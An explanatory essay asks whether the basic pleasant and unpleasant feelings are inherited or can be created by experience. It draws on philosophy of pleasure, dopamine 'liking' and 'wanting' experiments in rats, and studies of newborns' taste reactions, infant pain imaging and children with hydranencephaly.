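# Are the basic good and bad feelings fixed at birth, or can experience create new ones?

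## What would count as a new kind of good or bad feeling?

Pain, joy, fear, hunger and tenderness differ in many ways, but each feels good or bad. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about where such feelings come from. Some think every person inherits a set of them, and experience only determines what triggers them, how strong they are and which other feelings accompany them. Others think experience can create good or bad feelings outside that set. The evidence comes from the philosophy of pleasure, the study of infants, experiments on reward in animals, and research on the hormones of puberty and parenthood.

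Much of the discussion starts from ordinary reports, such as a woman telling a friend about first holding her child: "I had never felt anything like it." Even if she is sincere and remembers her earlier life correctly, her statement has five possible readings. She may feel the same tenderness for the baby that she used to feel for a younger brother or a dog. She may have felt this tenderness for babies before, but never this strongly. She may be feeling a new combination of joy, fear, pride and the thought that this child depends on her. Pregnancy and birth may have activated an inherited capacity that had been inactive until then. Or the experience may have created a kind of good feeling that nothing in her inheritance specified. Only on the last reading has experience created a new kind of feeling. Her words fit all five, so finding out what parents acquire requires other evidence.

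### Valence

A feeling's valence is how good or bad it feels to the person who has it. According to Barlassina, in *Valence*, an experience has valence if it feels pleasant, like happiness and elation, or unpleasant, like pain, fear and misery. Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, includes bodily pains and pleasures, emotions such as grief and anger, felt desires, and moods such as anxiety and cheerfulness. Because all of these have valence, a person or animal can compare them, for instance when weighing a meal against a risk.

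Valence is only one part of an emotional state such as fear. Carruthers describes three others: an appraisal of the situation, a change in bodily arousal, and an urge to act. Someone who meets a grizzly bear in a forest registers the bear as a threat, her heart speeds up, and she starts to run or freezes. Her fear also feels unpleasant, and this is its valence. A feeling can therefore be new as a whole because its appraisal or bodily arousal is new, even though its badness is of a familiar kind.

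The same caution applies to sensations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) distinguishes a sensation from the pleasure a person takes in it, because the pleasure can shrink or vanish while the sensation stays much the same. A hungry person may enjoy a sweet taste but be indifferent to it after a large meal. So someone who eats a mango for the first time has a new sensation, but the pleasure may not be of a new kind, even if they have never tasted anything like it. John Locke held that pleasure and pain are simple ideas that people can learn only by having them. Even if he was right, the capacity for these feelings could have existed before anyone felt them.

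### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure people take in a thing when they have it, and wanting is the pull towards it. The two usually occur together, but even in everyday life one can occur without the other. Carruthers points out in *Pleasure and Desire* that people enjoy finishing a tedious job without wanting it to go on.

The best-known experiment to separate the pursuit of a reward from the pleasure of it began as a test of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge (2024) recount how Berridge and colleagues tested this with a measure borrowed from infants. Babies, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. If dopamine produced pleasure,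 rats without it should stop licking their lips at sweet tastes. The experimenters destroyed rats' dopamine pathways with a nerve poison. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant regions never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord. Yet they showed the normal "liking" reactions when the experimenters ran a sugar solution into their mouths. They also learned to gape at the sweet taste after training that made it aversive, which counts against the idea that the "liking" reaction is only a reflex of the tongue.

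Conversely, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food without making them like it more. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

Not everyone agrees that "liking" and "wanting" are separate. Rats drink in bursts of licks, which get shorter when the sugar is weaker. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reviews findings that a dopamine-blocking drug also shortens them, as though the drink had become less pleasant. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that a single specification of a goal in the brain accounts for both the effort to reach it and the emotion on getting it. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and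 Motivation*, puts "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks when he means core reactions that may occur without any conscious feeling, and a rat's tongue movements are direct evidence only of those reactions. The separation is well supported for sweet tastes, but it may not hold in the same form for tenderness or pride.

Even so, the distinction between wanting and pleasure changes what to ask the new mother. She may be unable to leave the cot, and may wake at every sound, without feeling any new kind of pleasure. In that case, only the wanting is new. Or she may feel a new kind of pleasure while her wanting is of a familiar kind. Each of the five readings can be true of the wanting and false of the pleasure, or the reverse.

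A primary reward is something the brain treats as good without having learned to, such as sweetness or relief from cold. A learned reward, such as a banknote, becomes rewarding through a person's or animal's experience with it. Rolls's theory makes the same distinction between rewards that genes specify and rewards that learning sets up. The existence of learned rewards doesn't prove that there are learned feelings, because the pleasure of finding a banknote may be the same pleasure that a child takes in finding a sweet.

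### Three meanings of "innate"

People who call a feeling innate may mean that newborns have it, that it isn't learned, or that it reliably develops in members of the species. In *Innateness and the sciences*, Mameli and Bateson (2006) distinguish these and several other definitions, and find cases where each one fails to match the everyday meaning of the word.

Presence at birth is a poor test of whether a feeling is innate. Fetuses learn in the womb, so a newborn may already have learned something. And many traits that people readily call innate are missing in newborns. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, give the examples of teeth, beards and breasts. Babies have none of these, but nobody concludes that people learn to grow them. Cosmides and Tooby argue that any part of the inherited design, including the brain's programs, can mature at any age.

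Reliable development is also a poor guide to what is unlearned, because nearly everyone may learn the same thing at the same stage of life. Some researchers think people learn their everyday understanding of other people's minds this way. Mameli and Bateson consider a definition on which a trait is innate if it reliably appears at a particular stage of life, such as just after the birth of a first child. That definition would count a trait as innate even if nearly everyone learned it at that stage.

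Some philosophers would give up the word "innate", an option that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) discusses. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, keeps it for psychology and uses it to mean "unlearned", where learning is any process that extracts information from sensory input according to some set of rules. This is the meaning that matters for whether experience can create new feelings. In this sense, an inherited feeling may first occur at the age of forty, so its absence from a newborn does not show whether it was inherited or learned. Inherited feelings can also change. For example, people inherit a dislike of bitter tastes but can come to enjoy them.

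The definition is difficult to apply because, as Carruthers concedes, researchers find it extremely hard to tell maturation from learning, especially when experience affects maturation. His example is the link between a father's absence from the home and the age at which his daughter first menstruates. If the link is causal, family events affect when she starts menstruating, even though she doesn't learn to menstruate.

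### Five senses of "new feeling"

We can use these terms to name the five readings of the mother's sentence and pair each with an observation that would distinguish it from the reading next to it.

An old feeling has a new object when something that did not evoke it before now does. For example, an adult who spat out coffee as a child may now look forward to his morning cup. The history of the trigger distinguishes this from a change in strength. The object is new if coffee once gave him none of the pleasure he got from cocoa, whereas only the strength has changed if coffee always gave him a little of that pleasure and now gives him a great deal.

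New strength covers a familiar feeling that has become much stronger or weaker than the person has known it, such as the pleasure of cold water after a day's walk in the heat. Belief can also change a feeling's strength. Carruthers cites evidence that a wine tastes better to people who expect it to be good. A feeling of unprecedented strength can easily seem to be of another kind, so it helps to observe how it fades. A strong feeling should weaken through degrees that the person recognises, whereas in a mixture one feeling fades before the other, as when fear goes and joy stays.

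In a new mixture, old feelings combine with each other and with thoughts in a way the person has not felt before. Carruthers notes that a leap from an aeroplane can be terrifying or merely exhilarating, depending on whether the jumper believes that the parachute works. The wind and the pounding heart are the same either way. A first-time jumper may truthfully say that she has never felt anything like it, even though she has experienced each ingredient before. A mixture needs only its ingredients, so anyone who has them and can think the thought should be able to feel it, at any age and in any hormonal condition.

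A late-maturing state is different. The person inherits the machinery for it, but that machinery does not work until a later stage of life or a hormonal change. Sexual desire is the usual candidate. Good evidence for such a state comes from changing the body while keeping experience the same. If a hormone brings on the feeling in an animal whose surroundings and companions have not changed, and blocking the hormone prevents it, a new combination of old feelings is a poor explanation.

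A new kind of feeling would be a felt value that experience has created and that was not part of what we inherited. There is no agreed everyday example, which is why the question is disputed. A candidate might be the pleasure a listener reports in fugues after years of studying counterpoint, if she says it is unlike any she had before. For her report to count, the pleasure must not be a stronger version of what she used to get from songs, a mixture of pride, surprise and calm, or something that simply comes with age. The decisive way to rule out a late-maturing feeling is to compare people who have gone through the same bodily changes but have different histories. A late-maturing feeling should be much the same in all of them, whereas one created by experience should vary with their histories and be absent in those who never had the relevant experience.

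One person can have several of these changes at once. The new mother may feel a familiar tenderness more strongly than before, mixed with other feelings in a new way, with a hormonal change contributing to it.

### The two theses

According to the fixed-stock thesis, the valence of every good or bad feeling is of an inherited kind or combines several inherited kinds. Experience can direct these feelings at new objects, make them stronger or weaker, and mix them, but it cannot create a new kind of valence. The thesis is consistent with newborns lacking some inherited kinds, since these may mature late.

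The growing-stock thesis says that experience has given at least one person a new kind of good or bad feeling, one that the inherited machinery did not specify and that no combination of inherited kinds makes up. One clear case would establish the thesis. Finding many cases of merely redirected or amplified feelings would not strictly refute it, but each report that turns out to have a simpler explanation makes the thesis less needed.

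Both theses depend on what "specify" means. A brain must already have the capacity for any feeling it comes to have. If that capacity were enough to make a feeling part of the stock, the fixed-stock thesis would be trivially true. Cosmides and Tooby observe that people can learn to write because they have inherited mechanisms for acquiring language, though natural selection did not shape those mechanisms for writing. Writing itself is not inherited, even though the mechanisms that make it possible are. A defender of the fixed stock therefore has to claim that inheritance determines what a feeling is like, as well as making it possible.

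### What "unlocked by experience" leaves open

People often say that parenthood or first love "unlocks" a feeling. This can mean that the event starts up a late-maturing state whose machinery was complete without it, or that the event helps create a new kind of feeling by supplying something that shapes the result. The blue-headed wrasse, a fish that Cosmides and Tooby describe, is an example of the first. It lives in groups of one male and many females, and when the male dies, the largest female turns into a male. The change depends on a social event, but the fish does not learn from that event how to be male. A child learning English also needs experience, but she gets the content of the language from what she hears.

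*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Mike Robinson and Berridge, 2013) shows how a desire can be new to an animal without being new in kind. Experimenters slid a metal lever into a rat's cage each time before squirting its mouth with brine about three times as salty as seawater. After at least fifty pairings, the rats shrank from the lever. The experimenters then gave them injections that mimicked the brain's signals of severe salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced. The next day the lever appeared without brine, and the rats ran to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, though such brine had always tasted disgusting to them. When they received the brine later that day, their "liking" reactions were forty times as frequent as on any earlier day.

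The rats had learned that the lever meant salt, but they had had no chance to learn that salt was good, so the new wanting must have come from an existing mechanism that salt hunger switched on. The liking is harder to classify. The rats stuck out their tongues for brine just as they did for sugar. That could equally be a dormant pleasure specific to salt hunger or the ordinary pleasure of sweetness, now attached to salt without any learning.

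Experience may sometimes play a role between starting up a trait and shaping it. Mameli and Bateson describe mallard ducklings that recognise adult mallard calls better if they have heard their own calls inside the egg. Their own calls differ in many ways from the adult ones, so the ducklings are not simply learning the adult call by hearing it. But hearing their own calls does more than keep development going. If feelings develop like this, "late-maturing state" and "new kind" will be the ends of a range.

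It may also be impossible for a new kind to form. If all pleasures share one quality of pleasantness and differ only in amount and in what they accompany, there is very little scope for experience to create another kind. Researchers disagree about whether there is only one such quality. *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026) argues that the usual assumption treats two different things as one, the valence of particular experiences and an abstract measure of value that the brain uses to compare options.

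## Is pleasantness one quality or many?

Suppose a warm bath, a friend's joke and the weight of a sleeping baby all give the same pleasantness in different amounts. Then the fixed-stock thesis is true, because no experience can add a new kind of good feeling. A new parent may feel more pleasantness than ever before, along with sensations and thoughts she has never had, but it is the same pleasantness she gets from a warm bath.

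Even if pleasantness comes in several kinds, it doesn't follow that experience created any of them. People may inherit them all, as they inherit the capacities to taste sweet and bitter. The growing-stock thesis requires both that there is more than one kind of pleasantness and that experience created at least one of them.

### Valence as a measure of value

In an old form of the single-quality view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "simple picture", pleasure is one simple feature of experience, and experiences are good and attractive to the extent that they have it. Sizer (2013), in *The Two Facets of Pleasure*, finds versions of this view in Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasures differ only in quantity, and in G. E. Moore, who described a definite feeling that is the same in every kind of pleasure.

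Carruthers (2024) reaches a similar result, although he denies that pleasure is an intrinsic felt quality of experience. He holds that valence represents value, much as the sense of number represents quantity. A person can see that one flock of birds is larger than another without counting, and so can an animal with no concept of number. Similarly, the smell of bread gives a hungry person an impression of something good before she makes any judgement about it. The impression represents adaptive value, in that it tracks things that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, or things that a person has learned to associate with them. On this account, all pleasures represent adaptive value and differ in how much of it they represent.

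Part of the evidence comes from how people choose. Someone deciding between dinner with friends and an early night imagines each, feels something in response, and usually chooses the one that feels better, unless it conflicts with a goal she already has. Scientists who model such decisions combine the value of each outcome with its likelihood and the effort it takes. As Carruthers points out, valence enters this calculation twice, because effort is unpleasant. The calculation only works if things as different as company, sleep and effort can be compared on a common scale.

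Positive valence depends mainly on networks that link the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, with the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. Sizer describes a hypothesis by the psychologist Paul Rozin that the machinery for sensory pleasure came first, and evolution later put it to use for music, puzzles and other complex pleasures. This could explain how a concerto and a ripe peach both engage these networks. Based on such findings, Carruthers (2018), in *Valence and Value*, suggests that valence is a unitary natural kind, meaning a single category that exists in nature and not only in our way of sorting things.

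Both kinds of evidence are weaker than they look. Two pleasures can activate the same brain region and still differ because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the nerve cells there seem able to work in different modes and join different circuits. Also, most of the detailed evidence comes from rodents.

People can choose between things that have no quality in common, and Carruthers's own theory contains an example. Negative valence depends on networks largely separate from those for positive valence, involving the amygdala, the anterior insula and different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. Carruthers concludes that goodness and badness are two different magnitudes rather than the two halves of one scale. Yet people weigh pleasure against pain when they decide whether to see a dentist. If they can trade off two different magnitudes, they could also trade off two different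 kinds of pleasantness. They may make these comparisons using an abstract measure of value, which *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* distinguishes from felt pleasantness.

Carruthers's theory therefore allows two kinds of valence, but it is not obvious how it could allow a third. Anything that counted in favour of an option would represent it as good, and anything that counted against it would represent it as bad.

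### Valence as a command

Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, propose that valence is a command. On their view, when a man holds his hand under scalding water, his experience represents a burning disturbance in the hand and also contains the command "less of this experience", which makes the experience unpleasant. A pleasant experience contains the command "more of this experience". They call these commands reflexive because each is about the experience it belongs to.

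The theory is meant to explain how feelings motivate. The sight of an apple moves someone to reach for it only if he wants an apple. A toothache motivates him without a separate desire, and it motivates him to get rid of the toothache itself. The command explains why the feeling motivates on its own, and its reflexive content explains why he is moved to end that feeling.

Different pleasures share the command and differ in their other parts. Barlassina and Hayward accept the surprising consequence that an orgasm and a sip of white wine are pleasant in the same way. They point out that different pleasures share brain networks and that people compare pleasures easily. They also argue that when people try to say how two pleasures differ, they mention where each is felt, which sense it involves or how complex it is, and never a difference in pleasantness. This is suggestive, but it may only show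 that people lack words for such differences, just as English has few words for smells that are not alike.

They also cite a 57-year-old man whom Ploner and colleagues studied after a stroke had damaged the parts of his brain that handle bodily sensation. Laser pulses to his right hand felt like pinpricks from 200 millijoules upwards. On his left hand, he had no sensation of pain even at 600 millijoules, but from 350 millijoules he reported a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he wanted to avoid. He could not say whether it was hot, cold, burning or like a pinprick. Barlassina and Hayward take this to be the command on its own. Carruthers objects that their quotation leaves out the words "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder", which the man used to locate the feeling, and that he therefore did feel something bad happening in a part of his body. On either reading, the unpleasantness remained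 when nearly all of the sensation that normally goes with it was gone. That supports treating unpleasantness as a separate ingredient of pain, but it doesn't show that grief contains the same ingredient.

Carruthers has two further objections to the command theory. First, commands should show up in brain areas that plan action, but valence mostly shows up elsewhere. Second, people stare at gruesome accidents, even though a command for less of the experience should make them look away.

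The dispute makes little difference to whether there can be new kinds of valence. In *Beyond good and bad*, Barlassina observes that both sides treat valence as one natural kind found in all affective states. A command for more or less of an experience has a direction and a degree of urgency. Learning could attach the command to a new sensation or make it more urgent, but it could not give the command a direction other than more or less.

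One of Barlassina's examples, which Carruthers discusses, shows how much variety this still allows. A crowd applauds a general and a saint, and both feel proud. The general enjoys his pride, but the saint is mortified because he thinks a servant of God should be humble. Carruthers argues that the saint has two reactions. His deeds seem good to him, and then his pride in them seems a betrayal, which feels bad. On this account, pride itself has not turned from a pleasant feeling into an unpleasant one, though it may seem to have. A convert who felt this for the first time could truthfully call it unlike anything he had known, even though it would be a new mixture of two old valences.

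### Do pleasures feel alike?

One objection is that pleasures seem to have no feeling in common. Derek Parfit compared pleasures as different as drinking when very thirsty, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy, and could find no distinctive quality in all of them. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity problem. In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick looked for a constant feeling of pleasure and didn't find one, and Feldman, in *Utilitarianism, hedonism, and desert*, denies that there is one. The problem arises even within a single sense. Sizer asks what the first taste of ice cream on a hot day has in common with a mouthful of chilli that makes the eyes water.

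Many philosophers respond by denying that pleasantness is a felt quality. They say pleasures are united by an attitude people take to them, such as wanting the experience for its own sake. This view does not support the growing-stock thesis, because if pleasantness is not a felt quality, experience cannot create a new felt quality of pleasantness. It can only lead people to take the same attitude to more things.

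The attitude view also faces objections. Smuts (2011), in *The feels good theory of pleasure*, argues that it has the explanation backwards, since people want an experience to continue because it is pleasant. A person can also badly want to keep scratching an itch without enjoying it.

Labukt (2012), in *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, argues instead that if pleasures turn out to share no single felt tone, we should say that there are several pleasant tones. Only this view leaves open the possibility that experience could create new ones.

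But the observation behind the objection may be unreliable. Broi (2023), in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, criticises philosophers for relying so heavily on introspection. Failing to pick out a common ingredient by introspection does not show that it is absent. An untrained listener cannot pick out the notes in a chord. The flavour of a strawberry depends on both smell and taste, but people cannot separate the two by attending to the flavour. Those who gradually lose their sense of smell often complain first that they cannot taste. People can even miss an unpleasant feeling while they have it. Broi repeats Daniel Haybron's example of someone who stops noticing a refrigerator's whine and realises how unpleasant it was only when it stops.

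Smuts adds that people cannot recall past pleasures in enough detail to compare them. When the new mother says that her joy is unlike any other, she is comparing a present feeling with faded memories of earlier ones, so her failure to find a common quality is weak evidence that there is none.

Introspection does not support the other side either. Moen (2013), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, finds that the taste of ice cream, the feeling of being loved and the excitement of a detective story seem to share something, perhaps a kind of positive buzz. Labukt reports that he also looked for a shared quality and could not tell whether there was one.

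Philosophers who agree that all pleasures feel good can still disagree about whether there could be new kinds of pleasantness. Some compare pleasantness to loudness. A violin and a thunderclap sound different, but each has some degree of loudness, and nobody could discover a new kind of loudness. Others compare it to colour. Red and blue are both colours, yet they share no extra ingredient of "colouredness", and a person who had only ever seen red could still see blue for the first time. If pleasantness is like colour, pleasures can all feel good but differ in how they feel good. Broi doubts that introspection could tell us which comparison is right.

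### Candidates for different kinds of pleasure

If introspection cannot show how many kinds of pleasure there are, perhaps we can distinguish them by their effects. Aristotle held that every activity has its own pleasure, which strengthens that activity and gets in the way of others. He argued that pleasures with such different effects must differ in kind. This view best suits the listener who found a new pleasure in fugues, because she has developed a new activity and its pleasure comes with it. But a single quality of pleasantness could have the same effects if it held people's attention on whatever they were enjoying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that pleasure generally works this way.

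In the 1960s, Terence Penelhum proposed that there are two kinds of pleasure (Wolfsdorf, *Ancient and Contemporary Philosophical Conceptions of Pleasure*). Enjoying an ice cream requires attention to eating it, and stops when the eating stops. Being pleased that one has made the winning move at chess requires a belief, and the pleasure can last into the evening. A baby can enjoy milk but cannot be pleased that she has won at chess, so on this view children acquire a second kind of pleasure as they learn to think. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mood disorders and their treatments affect both sensory pleasures and pleasure in facts. This suggests that the two are not separate kinds, since independent pleasures would be unlikely to fail and recover together.

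Sizer makes a better-supported distinction between the excitement of pursuing something and the contentment of having it. Activity in the brain's dopamine pathways rises before an animal reaches its goal and drops just before it gets there, when a system that responds to opioids takes over. Buddhist commentators illustrated a similar distinction with a hot and weary desert traveller, who feels one kind of gladness when he first sees a pool in a shady wood and another when he rests after bathing in it.

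These may be two pleasures, or the first may be only wanting, without any pleasure, as the rat experiments suggest. If they are two pleasures, both are inherited, since rats have both systems. Pleasure would then come in more than one kind, but the kinds would still be fixed at birth.

### Mill's judges

John Stuart Mill gave the most famous argument that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed that one pleasure is higher in quality than another if people who know both would not give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying. By this test, only people who know both pleasures can judge, so someone who has never enjoyed poetry is not qualified to compare it with a game of cards.

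If both pleasures contained the same pleasantness, enough card games should make up for the loss of poetry. Refusing to give up poetry for any amount of card games therefore looks like evidence of a second quality.

The preference for poetry over cards has other possible explanations, however. People can enjoy only so many card games, and poetry may give them more pleasure than all of those games combined. Or they may value poetry for something besides pleasure, which would fit the philosopher L. A. Paul's view that experiences have value beyond pleasure and pain. The judges' tastes may also have changed. Someone who has spent ten years on poetry may no longer enjoy cards, so she would be comparing a pleasure she still has with one she only remembers.

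A mother might refuse to give up her love for her child in return for any number of good dinners. By Mill's test, that love is a higher pleasure than the dinners. But she may refuse because the child matters to her, not because of how the love feels. The test ranks her pleasures without showing whether their pleasantness differs in kind.

### Can valence tell one feeling from another?

If there is only one pleasantness and one unpleasantness, something else must account for the differences between feelings. Teroni's *Valence, Bodily (Dis)Pleasures and Emotions* describes a popular approach in psychology that adds one more dimension. James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett place every affective state on a map with two axes, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from sleepy to activated. The map captures some real differences. For example, joy after a good talk with a friend is calmer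 than joy at winning a prize.

Terror and rage are both unpleasant and highly activated, but people easily tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires the appraisal and the urge. Terror involves a sense of danger and an urge to escape, while rage involves a sense of offence and an urge to attack. Similarly, an itch can be as unpleasant as a pain, and Teroni suggests that pain differs in representing part of the body as damaged. He points to patients with pain asymbolia, who recognise a pinprick as painful but do not mind it, and may smile as the needle goes in. Their sensation still seems to be pain, but without the unpleasantness.

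*What Makes Emotions Positive or Negative* (2026) questions whether valence predicts much about emotions such as anger or joy, and argues that appraisals, urges and social functions explain their effects better. It suggests that valence may be more useful for describing how people feel about their feelings. On this proposal, people come to count an emotion as positive or negative by comparing it with how they wanted to feel and judging it by their goals and moral standards. Because goals and standards change with experience, a person could be ashamed of their anger at twenty and welcome the same anger at forty. Experience would then have changed how they judge the feeling without creating a new kind of valence.

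Valence is a poor predictor of which feeling someone has, but this doesn't show that valence comes in many kinds. We would expect the same result if all feelings shared the same two valences. Similarly, weight is a single quantity even though a cat and a sack of flour can weigh the same.

A mathematical model shows how much variety one quantity could produce. Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, starts from a number, λ, which measures how responsive a living system is and falls without limit as the system approaches death. The system also has internal signals, u, such as the activity of pain receptors and signals of its energy reserve. Valence is the rate at which changes in these signals raise or lower λ:

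v = (∂λ/∂u) · (du/dt)

The first factor is how strongly λ depends on the signals, and the second is how fast the signals are changing. A positive v feels good and a negative v feels bad. Because λ depends on all parts of the system, each part contributes a share of v, and these shares determine where the feeling seems to be. The pain of a cut finger comes largely from one place, while hunger reduces activity everywhere and so feels diffuse.

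Balduzzi also built a simulated body that learned how sensitive its pain receptors should be, and its injuries came to "hurt" in proportion to how much they harmed it. Learning changed the strength of the feeling but not its kind. The simulation shows that a single quantity is enough for feelings as different as hunger and the pain of a cut, though it cannot show that human valence is a single quantity.

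### What each view allows to be new

If there is only one kind of pleasantness and one kind of unpleasantness, people can still come to feel them about new things, at new strengths and in new mixtures, but they cannot acquire a new kind of either. Some states could also mature late. Sexual desire could arrive at puberty with its own triggers, urges and bodily sensations, but its pleasantness would be the same kind that an infant gets from milk and warmth. The attitude view has the same implications, except that what stays the same is an attitude rather than a feeling.

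If we inherit several tones, a late-maturing state could be new in a deeper way, because one of the tones might not be felt until puberty or parenthood. Someone who then felt it could correctly say she had never felt that kind of pleasantness before. The set of tones would still be fixed, because inheritance would have determined what the late one is like.

Experience can create a new kind of pleasantness only if the way pleasantness feels can depend on a person's history. The comparison with colour makes this conceivable but doesn't show that it happens, because a person who sees blue for the first time usually already had eyes that could detect it. Showing that the fugue listener's pleasure is different in kind would take evidence that her years of study changed the pleasantness itself, and not only what she hears, how closely she attends or how much she enjoys it.

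## Which feelings does a newborn have?

To find out whether experience has given someone a new feeling, we need to know which feelings they had before. Newborns are the natural place to start because they have had little experience outside the womb. They cannot describe what they feel, so researchers must infer it from their faces, behaviour and brain activity.

### Sweet and bitter tastes

In the 1970s, Jacob Steiner of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem tested babies three to ten hours after birth, before their first feed. He put a drop of sweet, sour or bitter solution on each baby's tongue and watched its face. *Taste-acceptance and taste-aversion reflected by behavioral manifestations in man and animals* (Steiner, 1997) reports that the babies reacted much as adults did. A sweet taste made them relax, smack their lips and sometimes smile briefly. A sour taste made them purse their lips,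 and a bitter one made them shut their eyes and gape. In *Neonatal facial expressions in response to different qualities and intensities of gustatory stimuli* (1983), coders scored the videotapes without knowing what the babies had tasted. Stronger solutions produced more of the reactions typical of each taste. Other researchers soon adapted Steiner's test for rats, and it became the measure of "liking" in the dopamine experiments.

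Later evidence casts doubt on the claim that newborns smile at sweet tastes. Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster coded newborns' faces muscle by muscle (reviewed in Forestell and Mennella, 2017, *The Relationship Between Infant Facial Expressions and Food Acceptance*). After a sweet taste, the babies relaxed and sucked but did not smile, and some briefly wrinkled their noses first. Bitter solutions did make them gape.

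It is harder to tell whether the faces express a feeling. Steiner also tested newborns who lacked most of the forebrain and saw the same reactions. He concluded that the brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, controls them, and he called them a reflex, which may involve no feeling. Newborns' faces also don't always match what they do. They gape at bitter urea, but until about two weeks old they drink as much of a weak sugar solution with urea in it as without. Adults' faces don't always match their feelings either. Steiner found that healthy young adults' faces agreed fairly well with their ratings of how pleasant a taste was. Patients with depression could still rate sweetness adequately, but they showed much weaker facial reactions to it.

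But besides moving newborns' faces, sugar also changed their crying, heart rate and movements in the experiments reported in *A new look at some old mechanisms in human newborns*. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* adds that sugar activates the body's own opioids, which contribute to liking, and that hospitals use it to relieve infants' pain during injections. A mouth reflex would not explain these effects, so sweetness probably feels good to a newborn.

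A newborn's reactions are incomplete even for tastes. Newborns drink salty and unsalted solutions in similar amounts, but by about six months babies prefer the salty ones, probably because their sense of salt matures. Experience also changes babies' reactions within months. Some babies with milk allergies drink a formula that tastes bitter and sour. Forestell and Mennella describe an experiment in which babies of four to nine months ate a bitter cereal. Of the breast-fed babies, 38 per cent gaped while eating it, as did 25 per cent of those on ordinary formula, but none of those on the bitter formula did. Experience with that formula had apparently weakened an inherited dislike.

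### Pain

In the 1980s, surgeons routinely operated on infants with drugs that stopped them from moving but without adequate pain relief. Earlier researchers had concluded that babies' reactions to injury were reflexes and that pain did not reach the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015), in *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, scanned the brains of ten newborns, on average three days old, and ten adults while pricking their feet. The pricks activated 20 brain regions in the adults, and 18 of these were also active in the newborns. The shared regions included the anterior cingulate cortex, where activity in adults rises and falls with how unpleasant a pain feels. Newborns also seemed more sensitive. A prick with a force of 128 millinewtons activated 14 per cent of the newborn brain but less than 1 per cent of the adult brain.

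The newborns showed no activity in the amygdala, which is involved in fear, or in the orbitofrontal cortex, which registers how good or bad something is and helps anticipate what comes next. Goksan and colleagues conclude that newborns probably feel pain much as adults do, though perhaps without all of its unpleasant qualities. They acknowledge that inferring an experience from brain activity is speculative, since a region that is active in adult pain may be active for other reasons too.

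Comparing whole patterns of brain activity is more reliable than comparing regions one by one. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* (Duff, Moultrie and colleagues, 2020) used two patterns that predict adults' reports of pain. One tracks how intense the pain is, and the other tracks how expectation, motivation and context change how much it hurts. In 37 newborns, pricks to the foot produced the intensity pattern but not the other one. This suggests that newborns feel something like the raw pain of a prick, and that the dread, the hope of relief and the thought of what the pain means come later. Adult pain would then be partly a mixture built up through experience.

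Another result makes it less certain that newborns find such pricks unpleasant. *Functional and diffusion MRI reveal the neurophysiological basis of neonates' noxious-stimulus evoked brain activity* compared newborns' responses with maps based on many earlier brain scans. The responses matched the maps for "pain" and "nociceptive" (relating to detecting bodily harm), but not the map for "unpleasant". One explanation is that newborns detect harm without minding it. Another is that the stimuli were too mild to be unpleasant, since researchers can only use mild ones on babies. The adults in Duff and colleagues' study rated the stronger of the two forces used on the newborns as mildly painful, and these forces do not normally distress babies. A third is that the map for unpleasantness, which comes from adults, may fit a newborn's brain poorly.

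Goksan and colleagues cite findings that sugar can make babies show fewer signs of pain without reducing the brain's response to the painful stimulus. The sugar may make the pain less unpleasant, or it may only quieten the baby.

### Children with little or no cortex

If newborns' feelings depend on evolutionarily old, deep parts of the brain, children who lose most of the cortex before birth should still have some of those feelings. In hydranencephaly, a stroke or other damage in the womb destroys most of the cortex, and fluid fills the space. Some children with the condition live for decades.

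In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, Merker (2007) describes a week he spent with five such children, aged ten months to five years, and their families. The children smiled and laughed, and when upset they cried and arched their backs. They preferred some toys, tunes and people to others. A familiar adult could start a game that took a child from smiling to giggling to excited laughter.

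*Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) later surveyed 108 people caring for such children. Of those who answered, 96 per cent said the child felt pain, 89 per cent said the child smiled, and 67 per cent said the child showed fear or dislike. The carers were volunteers from a parents' support group, and loving parents may see feelings that are not there. But they did not credit the children with every ability, as most said their child could not understand speech, and only 9 per cent had ever seen the child touch or rub a part of the body that hurt.

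Hydranencephaly usually spares some cortex, and that cortex might explain the children's reactions. Merker doubts this, because the surviving parts don't match what the children can do. The children usually hear better than they see, even though the damage often spares some visual cortex and rarely spares any auditory cortex. He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She smiled, though she had no working brain tissue above the brainstem.

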